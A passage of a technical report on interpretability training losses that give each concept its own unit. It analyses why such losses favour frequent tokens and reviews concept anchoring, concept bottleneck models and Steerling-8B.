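If the loss acts on only one layer, the concept can move to other layers. A single unit in layer 5 may become the only one there that responds to "the", while dozens of units in other layers also respond to it. Including every layer in the same column prevents this, but makes it harder to define a common scale. Oskin reports that something written before the second layer keeps only about a tenth of its direction by the output, compared with up to eight tenths for something written in the last third of the network. Two writing vectors of the same length can therefore have very different effects.

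A loss on the feed-forward units cannot confine information about the current token's identity to one unit, because the token's input vector already carries that information past those units. At best, one unit can be the only feed-forward unit that responds to a token such as "the".

Finally, a unit may have perfect purity and exclusivity but no influence on the prediction. Accounting for the length of its writing vector excludes a unit that writes nothing, but a unit could still write in a direction that later layers don't use, or other units could cancel its contribution. Cancellation is normal in language models. Across the eighteen models Oskin measured, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour.

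Ablation can reveal such an owner, but if removing it has little effect, the owner may be irrelevant or other units may have compensated for its removal. When Oskin removed the components that contributed most to a prediction in his baseline, the predicted token's score fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the amount their contributions implied. The remaining components compensated for the rest.

The loss could include ablation by temporarily setting a concept's owner to zero during training and rewarding the damage to that concept. This would require an extra pass through the network for each test, and it too has a loophole. Another unit could introduce an error whenever "the" appears, and the owner could cancel it. Removing the owner would then do a lot of damage, although the network would predict just as well without either unit.

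## Why do unit-centric losses favour frequent tokens?

Whether a unit-centric loss favours common tokens depends on how it measures activation. Purity uses mean activations, which give a common token no extra weight. Adding up all of a unit's outputs on each token is simpler, but common tokens then supply most of the total in nearly every unit. Training on these totals would strengthen each unit's response to the tokens that already dominate it and weaken its response to the rest. This prediction is derived from the loss formula, and no published experiment appears to have tested it directly.

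### Frequency inside the share

Let f(c) be the fraction of the text that consists of token c. The token's share of unit u's total activation is

q(c|u) = f(c) a(u,c) / Z, with Z = Σ_c f(c) a(u,c)

The token entropy of Takahashi and colleagues weights tokens in the same way. A unit-centric loss can minimise the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ q(c|u) ln q(c|u). If s(c) stands for f(c) a(u,c), this entropy equals ln Z − (1/Z) Σ s(c) ln s(c), and its derivative with respect to s(c) is (−ln q(c|u) − H) / Z. A small increase in a(u,c) raises s(c) by f(c) times as much, so the gradient is

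∂H/∂a(u,c) = (f(c)/Z) (−ln q(c|u) − H)

As with the column entropy, a response rises only if its share, here the token's share of the unit, is above e^(−H). A token's frequency both increases this share and multiplies the gradient.

Suppose a text has only two distinct tokens, one making up 99 percent of it and the other 1 percent. Unit 1 responds 0.6 to the frequent token and 0.5 to the rare one. Unit 2 responds more strongly to the rare token, at 0.9 compared with 0.5 for the frequent one.

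| | Frequent token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unit 1's total activation | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Share of unit 2's total activation | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Unit 1's share of the response to the token | 55% | 36% |
| Unit 2's share of the response to the token | 45% | 64% |

The first two rows show the shares in a unit-centric loss. The frequent token has nearly all of the share in both units, including unit 2, which prefers the rare token. For unit 2, H is 0.09 and the threshold e^(−H) is 91 percent. The gradient is −0.14 for the frequent token and 0.08 for the rare one, so training raises the unit's response to the frequent token and lowers its response to the rare one. If training could adjust the activations directly, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no task loss, unit 2 would stop responding to the rare token after about 140 steps, and its response to the frequent token would then be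 1.03.

Unit 2 could move towards the rare token only if its response to the frequent token first fell from 0.5 to below 0.0091, which is 1/99 of its response to the rare token. Until then, removing the rare token's small share lowers the entropy fastest.

The last two rows show each unit's share of each token in a concept-centric loss. Weighting by frequency does not change these shares, because f(c) multiplies every entry in a token's column and cancels on division by the column total. Unit 1 has the larger share of the frequent token and unit 2 has the larger share of the rare one, so minimising the entropy of each column gives each token its own unit.

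With a real vocabulary, the unit-centric bias is present from the first step. Suppose a new unit responds equally to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law, which natural text approximately follows). The threshold e^(−H) is then 0.052 percent, and only the 169 most frequent tokens have frequencies above it. They make up half of the text but 0.3 percent of the vocabulary. Training would strengthen the unit's response to these tokens and weaken its response to the other 50,088. The response to the most frequent token would rise nearly a thousand times as fast as the response to the hundredth most frequent.

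Random differences between units would let them settle on different tokens, but mostly on frequent ones. Just to offset the difference in frequency, a unit would have to start with a response to the second most frequent token that is twice as strong as its response to the first. For the 10,000th most frequent token, the response would have to be 10,000 times as strong.

### Rare tokens get fewer updates

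Rare tokens remain at a disadvantage even without the frequency weight, because training can adjust a response to a token only when that token is in the batch. With batches of 32,768 tokens, a token with a frequency of one in a million appears about once every 31 batches.

The best analysis of this imbalance concerns token embeddings. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, derive a limit on how much training signal the embedding of a rare token can get compared with that of a common one. They measure the signal by adding up the squared length of the gradient over all training steps. The ratio of the rare token's signal to the common token's is at most

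ε · BT · G² / (κ · G²_min)

where ε is the rare token's frequency, BT is the number of tokens in a batch, and κ is the probability that a batch contains a token with the common token's minimum frequency, c. The derivation has three assumptions:

- each position in a batch is an independent draw from the token frequencies;
- the squared gradient in one step never exceeds G²;
- whenever the common token is present, its squared gradient is at least G²_min, which is above zero.

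For text from Wikipedia, they use a rare token with a frequency of 8.3 × 10⁻⁹, a common token with a frequency of 0.0083 and batches of 16,384 tokens. Assuming that G² is ten times G²_min, they put the limit at 10⁻⁵. But to get this figure, they approximate κ, which is a probability, as c × BT, and that works only if the product is well below 1. Here the product is 136, and by their own calculation κ is very close to 1. With that value, their formula gives a limit of about 0.0014, which means that the common token gets at least 735 times as much signal, rather than 100,000 times.

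Their count of updates has a similar problem. Over 200 billion training tokens, they expect about 1,660 updates for the rare embedding and 1.66 billion for the common one, but the second figure is how many times the common token occurs. Training takes only about 12.2 million steps, and an embedding gets at most one update per step, so the ratio of updates is roughly 7,400 to one instead of a million to one. The imbalance is still very large, and the true difference in signal may be well above the guaranteed minimum, because the gradients from a common token's many occurrences in a batch can add up.

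Tokens in real text aren't independent, but this doesn't invalidate the limit. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) show in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* that a word such as "Tokyo" occurs many times in a few documents and not at all in most. Such a token appears in fewer batches than it would if tokens were drawn independently, which increases its disadvantage.

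The limit applies more closely to a column in a concept-centric loss than to a feed-forward unit, whose weights receive gradients from every token that activates it. If the loss gives equal weight to every distinct token in the batch, "the" gets one column update per batch, however often it occurs, and the one-in-a-million token gets one every 31 batches. The rare token's response therefore takes longer to concentrate in one unit, and in the meantime updates for other tokens may change the weights it depends on.

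In a unit-centric loss, a token's absence from some batches can change which token a unit ends up with, even if the loss uses mean activations. Suppose a unit responds 0.5 to token A, 0.4 to each of nine other common tokens and 0.9 to a rare token R. The common tokens are in every batch, and R is in one of every 31. In the other 30 batches, R is left out of the comparison, so A has the largest share of the unit's response. Training on those batches raises the unit's response to A and lowers its responses to the other nine.

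Entropy depends only on the ratios between the responses, so small gradient steps leave the sum of their squares unchanged. By the time the nine other responses reach zero, A's response has risen to √(0.5² + 9 × 0.4²) = 1.3. R's response has had few updates and is still only about 0.93. From then on, even the batches that contain R push its response down, because A's response is now larger. The unit ends up selective for A, a common token, although it originally responded almost twice as strongly to R as to A.

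A running average can prevent this outcome. If R's last measured mean stays in the row when R is absent, R still counts as a competitor. With the same starting numbers, A's response then peaks at about 0.8, below R's, and declines.

### Early leads

A unit-centric loss amplifies the lead of the token that starts with the largest share of a unit, just as the column entropy amplifies a unit's initial lead.

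Such leads can grow even without an entropy term. Softmax turns scores into shares that add up to 1, and *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) finds that training tends to push nearly all of the share onto one item. In one experiment, a small transformer classified inputs in which any single token was enough to identify the class. The model could have spread its attention over all the tokens, but it concentrated on a few, and changing a single token could easily reverse its predictions. The effect gradually disappeared as the model got more layers and attention heads. A loss that uses softmax to divide a token among units would probably show the same tendency, though the study isn't about ownership.

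Early leads favour frequent tokens if those tokens get owners first. Zhang and colleagues trained two language models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and found that both learned to predict common tokens such as "the", "of" and the comma within about 3,000 steps, and less common tokens much more slowly. This is only indirect evidence about which tokens would get owners first, because it concerns the tokens a model predicts, whereas ownership concerns the tokens it reads.

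With a concept-centric loss, many units may already own common tokens by the time a rare token's column starts to concentrate. If the unit that responds most strongly to the rare token is one of these, the loss will concentrate the rare token's response in that unit, unless a penalty or an assignment rule prevents it.

The losses therefore differ in how much each cause affects them:

| | Frequency weighting | Missing batches | Early leads |
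|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-centric, total activation | Strong bias | Adds to the bias | Remain |
| Unit-centric, mean activation | None | Can give the unit to a common token | Remain |
| Concept-centric | None | Delay rare tokens | Remain |

### Correcting for frequency

Dividing by each token's number of occurrences is the simplest way to remove the frequency weight, and it doesn't require the concept-centric form. In the two-token example, it gives the rare token 64 percent of unit 2 and leaves the frequent token with 55 percent of unit 1, so a unit-centric loss assigns both correctly.

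The disadvantage is that the means for rare tokens are noisy. In one batch, the mean for "the" may come from more than a thousand occurrences and the mean for a rare token from one. Among thousands of tokens that occur once, some will activate a unit strongly by chance or because of their context, and the loss may push the unit towards a different rare token in each batch. A common remedy is to add a constant to the count before dividing. If the constant is 10, a single activation of 0.9 counts as 0.9/11, or about 0.08, while a mean of 0.5 over 1,300 occurrences hardly changes. This brings back some of the advantage of common tokens, but frequency makes little difference among tokens with many more than ten occurrences. A running average over many batches reduces the noise without this bias, but reacts more slowly to changes in the weights.

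Balanced sampling is harder to apply to text than to a set of labelled pictures, because rare tokens come with common ones around them. A 2,048-token passage chosen because it contains a rare token once will still contain about 82 occurrences of a token that makes up 4 percent of ordinary text. Choosing such passages more often also changes what the model learns to predict. It is better to keep the text sampling unchanged and have the ownership loss use the same number of occurrences of each token in the batch. This removes the frequency weight, but it can't include tokens that are missing from the batch.

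Another option is to cap the number of units per token. If each token may have only one unit, the frequent token in the example gets unit 1, and unit 2 is available for the rare token. But if the loss still uses total activation, the cap mainly prevents duplicates. Units would still tend to match the most frequent tokens available, so a layer of 3,072 units would cover roughly the 3,072 most frequent tokens. Under Zipf's law, these make up about 75 percent of the text. This may be a sensible use of scarce units, but designers should choose it deliberately.

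### Lessons from competitive learning

Competitive learning, an older family of training methods, has dealt with similar problems since the 1980s. Its units compete for each input, and the one whose weights are closest moves them even closer. A few units can then win nearly every input while the others never learn. In 1988 DeSieno proposed adding a "conscience" that makes it harder for frequent winners to win again. Each unit gets a bonus of

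b_u = C (1/N − p_u)

where N is the number of units, p_u is the unit's recent share of wins and C sets the strength. The bonus is negative for a unit that wins more than its equal share.

Applying the conscience directly to tokens would do more harm than good, because it equalises the number of occurrences that each unit wins. In the two-token text, unit 2 would win half of all occurrences: the 1 percent that are the rare token and another 49 percent that are the frequent token. The frequent token would still account for 98 percent of unit 2's wins, and it would now have two units instead of one. For ownership, p_u has to be the unit's share of distinct tokens, so that each unit wins one token.

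Mixture-of-experts models have the same problem on a larger scale. They contain many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues observed that the router tends to favour the same few experts, which then train faster and are chosen even more often. They added a loss that evens out the experts' use, and many later models include a similar one. Such losses generally balance the number of token occurrences each expert processes, because they are meant to spread the computation. With 64 experts and one expert per token, an equal load is 1.6 percent of the text for each. A token that makes up 5 percent of the text would have to be divided among at least four experts, so no single expert could own it.

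Vector quantisation replaces each input vector with the nearest entry in a learned list of codes. Many versions update only the codes they use, so a code far from every input may never change. Researchers call these dead codes. Similarly, a ReLU unit that outputs zero on a token gets no gradient from that token. But a unit-centric loss can fail even when every unit is active, because many units may respond to the same common token.

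One remedy is to restart a dead code at a randomly chosen input from the current batch, as was done in Jukebox, a model that generates music (Dhariwal et al., 2020). A random occurrence from the two-token text would be the frequent token 99 times out of 100, so for ownership, the restart should first choose among distinct tokens, preferably those without an owner.

### A clustering loss that skips small groups

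Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, use a loss with some of these features. They attach small modules to the layers of a pretrained transformer and make a text classifier predict from the modules' outputs. They call each output dimension a "concept", but it is a unit in this report's terms, because the dimensions have no labels during training.

One term of their loss encourages each dimension to respond consistently. It assigns every token occurrence in the batch to the dimension with the largest absolute activation, then penalises the squared distance between each occurrence's activation vector and its group's average. The term skips dimensions with too few occurrences to avoid computing an average from one or two examples. As a result, a dimension that rarely has the largest activation gets no training from this term, like a dead code.

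Frequent words also have more influence on the average. If 95 of a dimension's 100 occurrences are the same common word, that word almost entirely determines the centre towards which the loss pulls the other five. This follows from the formula, but Ranjbar and colleagues don't report which words dominate their groups.

Ranjbar and colleagues also describe a term that discourages overuse of the same few dimensions. In its full form, it penalises labels whose examples use too narrow a set of dimensions, and pairs of examples or labels that use dimensions too similarly. The first penalty works against ownership, which requires a concept to use as few units as possible. The term skips labels with too few examples in the batch. The researchers used versions of it for news topics and toxic comments, but turned it off for 28 emotion labels, which often share evidence.

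On the emotion labels, the classifier with concept dimensions did worse than an ordinary fine-tuned model, and the gap was largest for rare labels:

| Test examples per label | Number of labels | Change in F1 | Change in F1 with a frozen, already trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 8 | −0.124 | −0.049 |
| 100 to 249 | 12 | −0.046 | −0.0005 |
| 250 to 499 | 6 | −0.033 | +0.0017 |
| 500 or more | 2 | −0.029 | −0.0016 |

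Ranjbar and colleagues also trained their model without the extra loss terms for interpretable units, and its average F1 over all labels was 0.451, the same as with them. The drop in performance on rare labels therefore probably comes from making the classifier predict through a small set of new dimensions, not from the extra terms. Training the encoder on the task first removes much of the drop. Some of the rare labels also have very few test examples, including "grief" with six.

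### Frequency in ordinary training

Common tokens activate a large share of the features in a language model. Zhang and colleagues ran about 5 million tokens through Gemma2-9B and decomposed its activations using sparse autoencoders with about a million features. They linked a token to a feature if the token activated it at least once. In a middle layer, the full stop was linked to 51 percent of the active features, and the ten most frequent tokens combined were linked to 76 percent. The ten tokens were linked to 49 percent in an earlier layer and 68 percent in a later one. In their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap between common and other tokens widened during training.

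One activation is enough to link a feature to a token, so a token that occurs hundreds of thousands of times has far more chances to be linked than a rare one. Features linked to the full stop don't necessarily represent it. Zhang and colleagues argue that common tokens reactivate features from the preceding text, and in their examples a feature for Russia becomes active again on the words and punctuation after "Russia". This suggests that common tokens would have non-zero entries in most rows of a response matrix. Weighting those entries by frequency could then turn a weak response caused by context into a dominant share.

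*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) finds that features for single tokens in the first layer of GPT-2 small favour tokens of medium frequency, which at first seems to conflict with a bias towards frequent tokens. Tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 account for 66.5 percent of these features, and the 1,000 most frequent tokens for only 5.7 percent. The paper suggests that medium-frequency tokens are common enough to justify their own feature, while the most frequent ones depend more on context.

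However, these groups contain very different numbers of tokens:

| Frequency rank | Tokens in the group | Share of single-token features | Share per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | about 9,000 | 66.5% | 7.4% |
| Above 10,000 | about 40,000 | 27.8% | 0.7% |

Per token, the most frequent group has nearly as many features as the middle group and about eight times as many as the rare group. Sparse autoencoders seem to underrepresent rare tokens, but they don't use most of their single-token features for a few very common tokens, as a network trained with a frequency-weighted unit-centric loss would. This makes sense because a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, and a second copy of the feature for "the" would barely improve the reconstruction.

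*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model whose units perform explicit logical operations. The clearest of its few readable units has an input that fires on common tokens such as commas, line breaks and "the", and it separates them from content words such as "Nintendo". This unit represents common tokens as a class rather than a single token. It is only one example, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

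*No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) found that ordinary networks do have especially influential units for rare tokens, although not one unit per token. The study examined the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 XL and several Pythia models, replacing each unit's activation with its mean and measuring the absolute change in prediction loss. For common tokens, influence fell smoothly from the most to the least influential unit, following a power law. For rare tokens, the 15 to 20 most influential units had clearly more influence than this curve predicted. These units didn't form clusters with correlated activations.

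These units aren't owners, because each affects the loss on rare tokens as a group. The absolute change in loss also doesn't show whether a unit helps or hinders the prediction, and a unit that raises or lowers the scores of all rare tokens together would also qualify. Liu defines "rare" in two ways, using a split at the median frequency in one place and a limit of 100 occurrences in the training text in another.

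*Distributed Specialization*, an abstract on the same models and the same kind of unit, reports that the influential units emerge gradually during training and that their weights become increasingly different from those of other units. This suggests that ordinary training can still develop units for rare tokens later, at least for predicting them as a group, and is evidence against the simple account that common tokens take the useful units early and rare tokens never get any. But ordinary training has no term that pushes a unit's smaller responses towards zero, so we can't tell from this whether rare tokens would recover under an ownership loss.

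Rare tokens also benefit when each token has its own parameters. Jaiswal and colleagues added several tables to a transformer, each with a separate vector for every token, and let every layer use them. In a model whose main network had a billion parameters, eight such tables lowered the prediction loss by 0.704 on the rarest tenth of tokens and by 0.068 on the most frequent tenth. The network also used the tables more for rare tokens, giving the tables 47 percent of the available weight for the rarest tenth and 11 percent for the most frequent tenth.

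Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the improvement to a stronger training signal for rare tokens, because each appearance now updates several vectors. But the number of appearances stays the same, and the tables add many parameters, so the extra capacity may explain part of the gain. The result still supports the view that rare tokens benefit more than common ones from dedicated parameters. A loss that gives most units to common tokens would therefore favour the tokens that probably benefit least.

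A direct test of entrenchment would have to vary frequency while holding everything else constant. One could take several hundred common words and replace a random 1 percent of each word's occurrences with a new token that has no other use. The two tokens would then have the same meaning and contexts, but the original would be 99 times as common. Training the same network with each form of the loss would show how often the rarer token gets an owner, and recording the response matrix throughout training would show whether it loses units that initially preferred it.

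## What happens when a concept's place is chosen in advance?

Assigning a concept to a unit before training keeps the unit from drifting to whichever token dominates it, and lets a rare concept have a unit as easily as a common one. But someone has to label examples of the concept. Researchers have moved a concept to a chosen coordinate with very few labels, though only in small networks. Keeping other concepts out of that coordinate takes extra loss terms, and showing that the network has no second copy of the concept elsewhere is even harder.

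### Three earlier designs

In 2018 Quanshi Zhang and colleagues published a loss for the filters of image networks. A filter is a unit that the network applies at every location, so it produces a map of activations instead of a single number. The loss is

L_filter = −I(X; T)

where I is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), X is the filter's map and T is an ideal template. Each possible location has a template with a single peak there, and one further template, negative everywhere, stands for images outside the filter's category. The loss is therefore lowest when the filter has one clear peak on pictures of its category and stays silent on all others. In practice, such a filter tends to settle on one part of an object, such as a cat's head.

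This fixes a concept's place only loosely. The designer supplies category labels but doesn't choose which part of an object each filter detects, and in networks with several categories, each filter is assigned to the category whose images activate it most. That makes the loss unit-centric, so ten filters could all end up detecting a cat's head.

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, fix the place completely. A first stage predicts a list of labelled concepts ĉ from the input, with one unit for each, and a second stage predicts the answer from those units alone. When both stages train together, the loss is

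L = L_task(ψ(ĉ), y) + λ Σⱼ L_j(ĉⱼ, cⱼ)

where ψ is the second stage, y is the correct answer and L_j penalises errors on concept j. A user can correct a wrong concept value by hand, and the second stage then works from the corrected value. The original design needs a label for every concept on every training example.

In the same year, Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed concept whitening, which replaces a normalisation step inside an ordinary image network. It first rescales the layer's activations z so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, then rotates them:

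u = Qᵀ W (z − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation, W does the rescaling and Q is a rotation. Training alternates between the ordinary loss and an alignment loss, −Σⱼ mean(uⱼ on examples of concept j), which turns axis j towards concept j. Whitening puts all coordinates on a common scale, which is necessary for comparing their exclusivity. But two uncorrelated coordinates can still carry information about the same concept, and the alignment loss doesn't penalise an axis for responding to other concepts.

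### Anchoring with rare labels

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, reduce the need for labels by fixing the place of one or two concepts and letting the network arrange the rest. They first divide each activation vector by its length, so that every input becomes a point ẑ on a sphere of radius 1. The training loss then has three parts:

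- The task loss is the network's ordinary error.
- The separation loss is the average of (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over all pairs of examples in a batch. The large exponent makes it a very local force. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99 contributes 0.37, and a pair at 0.90 contributes about 0.00003.
- The concept loss moves labelled examples to a chosen place. For a single direction v it is 1 − ẑ · v, the "anchor". For a concept that needs several dimensions, it is the sum of the squared coordinates outside a chosen group.

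The concept loss also has repulsive versions that push examples away from a direction or out of a coordinate. These versions need no labels because they apply to every example.

Suppose the anchor for red is the first axis, (1, 0, 0, 0), and an example labelled red lies at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). Its anchor loss is 0.4. Because the vector's length is fixed, the loss reaches zero only at (1, 0, 0, 0), where every other coordinate is zero. An anchor loss of zero therefore gives red an exclusivity of 100 percent within the layer. The loss does not improve purity, because it is computed only from examples labelled red, and other colours may use the first coordinate too.

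Fraser and Wielopolski tested the method on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The inputs are colours, given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1, and the compressed version has four or five coordinates. These coordinates have no activation function, so they can be negative and a fixed owner that starts at zero still receives a gradient.

The labels are rare and deliberately unreliable. Each time a colour appears in training, it gets the label "red" with probability

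0.08 × [r (1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

Pure red gets the label 8 percent of the time and orange (1, 0.5, 0) about 0.8 percent of the time. In a typical run, 83 of 96,064 training examples had the label, or 0.09 percent.

The supervision is less sparse than that percentage suggests. The training set is a grid of 512 colours, so each colour appears about 188 times and can get the label each time. By the formula, about 30 colours, or 6 percent of the grid, would get the label at least once. Pure red would get about 15 of the labels and its neighbours the rest. The result shows that anchoring tolerates noisy labels, but it is weaker evidence that labelling 0.09 percent of examples would be enough for a concept whose examples are all different.

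The method also needs careful tuning. Fraser and Wielopolski changed the weights of the loss terms during training according to hand-made schedules, and they could not find fixed weights that worked well.

### Suppressing red

Suppression changes activations while the network runs and leaves the weights alone. It removes the part of the activation that points towards the anchor:

ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ · v) v

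A pure red input at (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes all zeros, so the decoder produces a colour from its constant terms alone. If that colour is middle grey, the mean squared error for red is 0.25. In the four-coordinate network, the error for red was 0.28, while the errors for lime, purple, cyan, black, grey and white stayed at zero to two decimal places.

Colours near red lost accuracy in proportion to the square of their similarity to red. The anchored coordinate is therefore a graded detector, and it would not be pure in a response matrix with separate columns for red and orange.

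Suppression was reliable across 60 runs with different starting weights. Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity as R², the share of the variation in error that similarity to red explains. R² averaged 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The effect also occurred in a simpler version with no other anchored concept, where the error for red rose by 0.23.

### Removing red permanently

Permanent removal sets to zero all the weights that write to or read from the anchored coordinate. In the network with attraction only, this damaged cyan as much as red:

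| Increase in reconstruction error | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple, black, grey, white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction only, suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attraction only, weights set to zero | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| With repulsion, suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With repulsion, weights set to zero | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Cyan is the opposite of red, with no red and full green and blue. The anchor put red at the positive end of the first axis and left the negative end free, so the network represented cyan there. Zeroing the coordinate removed both colors. Suppression left cyan intact because, in the detailed version of the formula, it acts only on activations with a positive component along the anchor. The simple formula above would have erased cyan too.

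Because a response matrix counts negative activations as zero, it would show no response to cyan on this coordinate.

To isolate the coordinate, Fraser and Wielopolski added two repulsive terms. One penalises the square of the first coordinate on every example, and the other penalises any example on the negative side. Both seem to conflict with the anchor, because a red example at 1 incurs the full squared penalty. The schedule resolves this by clearing the coordinate first, then letting the anchor dominate from about step 200 of 1,500. After this training, zeroing the weights removed red and left cyan intact.

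Apart from repulsion, the isolated network also had five coordinates instead of four, and two hidden layers of 10 units on each side instead of one layer of 16. The extra coordinate probably matters. Unit vectors in four dimensions form a three-dimensional surface, which has just enough dimensions for three colour channels. If every colour but red has to keep its first coordinate at zero, those colours are left with a two-dimensional surface, which is one dimension too few. With five coordinates, the remaining surface has three dimensions again. In this network, then, reserving a place for one colour uses up a coordinate that the others could have used.

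Removal was also less reliable than suppression. Its selectivity averaged 0.86 over 60 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The table shows one network of each kind. Fraser and Wielopolski chose each network for its high selectivity from the runs that best balanced selectivity against the other losses, so an average run would look worse.

They describe the error of 0.34 as close to a theoretical bound of one third, but one third is the expected error for a random colour, and the error can be higher. An output of cyan for a red input would have an error of 1. More importantly, a large error shows that the output is wrong, but the network might still be able to distinguish red from other colours. If it turned every red input into the same dark green, the error would be high but red would still be identifiable.

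A stricter test would be to train a new decoder on the remaining four coordinates and see whether it recovers red. Fraser and Wielopolski suspect that traces of red may survive. Removing the anchored coordinate leaves red inputs with unusually short activation vectors before they are rescaled to length 1, so someone who inspects those lengths could discover what is missing. Further training could also restore the concept, as it did in Lo and colleagues' pruned language models.

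The method extends to concepts that don't fit on one axis. In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to two coordinates, where the hues formed a circle. Zeroing both coordinates raised the error by 0.16 to 0.33 for red, lime, cyan and purple, while black, grey and white remained intact.

### Anchoring in a transformer

An autoencoder passes all information through a single narrow channel, whereas a transformer has many layers and token positions, each of which can hold its own version of a concept. In 2026 the same project therefore anchored red in a small transformer that learns to mix colours. It trains on equations such as "red + blue = purple", with 216 colours, and its hidden state has 64 coordinates and is again rescaled to length 1. The colours appear only as arbitrary tokens, so the model has to learn from the equations how they relate.

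The labels are meant to resemble those that would be available for real text. They apply to whole equations, so a label doesn't show which token is red. A red equation gets the label only 8 percent of the time, and nearby colours sometimes get it too. About 0.12 percent of training lines have a label. Pure red accounts for 31 percent of labelled lines, and the ten reddest colours account for 85 percent.

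The first version pulled every position in a labelled equation equally towards the first axis. This moved red there, along with the plus sign, the equals sign and the other colour in the equation, and colour representations in general shifted towards red. Adding the repulsive term, which pushes all activations off the axis, restored the separation between colours.

A second change dealt with the positions. The researchers replaced the average distance to the anchor with a soft minimum, which can be written as

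−(1/ω) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(−ω dᵢ)]

where dᵢ is the distance at position i of n, and ω controls how strongly the closest position dominates. If two positions are at distances of 0.2 and 0.8 and ω is 10, the closer one gets about 400 times as much of the pull. The alignment then settled mostly on the red token itself. Like the entropy losses described earlier, this amplifies an early lead, here among positions instead of units. It isn't clear that the red token is the best place in deeper layers, where the model may need the information at the position that produces the answer.

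The share of exactly correct answers in every anchored version stayed within 0.02 of the unanchored model's. Linear probes recovered the arrangement of the colours about as well as they did without anchoring, though that comparison was noisy.

These results concern placement only. The researchers had not yet suppressed red or removed its weights in the transformer, so they had no evidence that the model gets its information about red from the anchored axis. Redness might also remain in the other 63 coordinates. One could test this by projecting out the axis at every layer and measuring accuracy on equations with red. If the model still answered them correctly, it would have to be using a copy of red stored elsewhere.

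### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has applied a form of the concept bottleneck to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The figures below are the company's own, from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* and the earlier *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025).

Steerling-8B learns by filling in tokens that the training procedure has hidden. Between its last transformer layer and its output, a concept module splits the hidden state h into three parts:

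h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, represents more than 33,000 named concepts. Each concept has one unit with an activation between 0 and 1 and a learned vector, and k̂ is the sum of the vectors multiplied by their activations. The second part, û, has the same form but represents about three times as many concepts, which are unnamed. The third part, ε, is the remainder, h − k̂ − û. The model's score for each possible token is a linear function of h̄, so it divides exactly into contributions from individual concepts and a remainder.

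If ε is h − k̂ − û, the breakdown would be exact even if the named concepts were meaningless. The three parts add up to h whatever values the concept units take, so outside training the output layer receives the same vector it would have received without the module. An edit to a concept unit changes the prediction only if ε stays fixed, because recalculating ε would cancel the edit.

Whether the concepts matter therefore depends on training. Guide Labs randomly drops ε, at a rate of 0.1 in the main training phase and 0.3 in a shorter second phase, so that the model can't depend on it too heavily. The version that Ismail and colleagues described had no ε, so everything had to pass through named or unnamed concepts. In later tests, leaving ε out made the model noticeably less capable, so Guide Labs kept it.

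#### What the labels supervise

The named concepts were generated largely automatically. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to samples of text. Guide Labs grouped these tags into concepts and trained a second model to label 11 billion passages. In a small test, people looked at the words most characteristic of each of 100 concepts. They recognised an idea in 55 percent of their answers and judged the words incoherent in 17 percent.

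A label applies to a whole passage, typically around 150 tokens, so the loss first combines the activations k_t at the passage's tokens into one probability:

P = 1 − Π (1 − k_t)

The loss then penalises the difference between P and the label. One strong activation can satisfy a positive label, but so can many weak ones. For example, an activation of 0.01 on each of 150 tokens gives a P of 0.78. The loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a unit fires on the words that express its concept.

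Ismail and colleagues describe concepts without a label as unknown rather than absent, but their loss is the standard one, which treats a missing label as zero. If the labelling model misses a concept that is present, training pushes that concept's unit to stay inactive when the concept appears.

Two further losses constrain the unnamed concepts. One trains them to reproduce whatever part of h the correct named concepts don't explain, and the other penalises correlation between k̂ and û.

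Guide Labs reports that after both phases of training, concepts supply 87.6 percent of the absolute contributions to token scores and ε supplies the rest. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 0.5 to a token score, unnamed concepts 8 and ε 1.2, concepts would supply 87.6 percent of the total, but named concepts only about 5 percent. Judging how much of the model a person can read requires the share for named concepts alone.

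#### What the module costs

The module contains about 4 percent of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size average 57.8 percent, ranging from 48.2 for Llama 2 7B to 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. Guide Labs estimates that they used 2 to 16 times as much computation as Steerling-8B. This comparison can't isolate the module's effect on the scores, because the models also differ in data and design, and most of the other models' scores come from their developers' reports.

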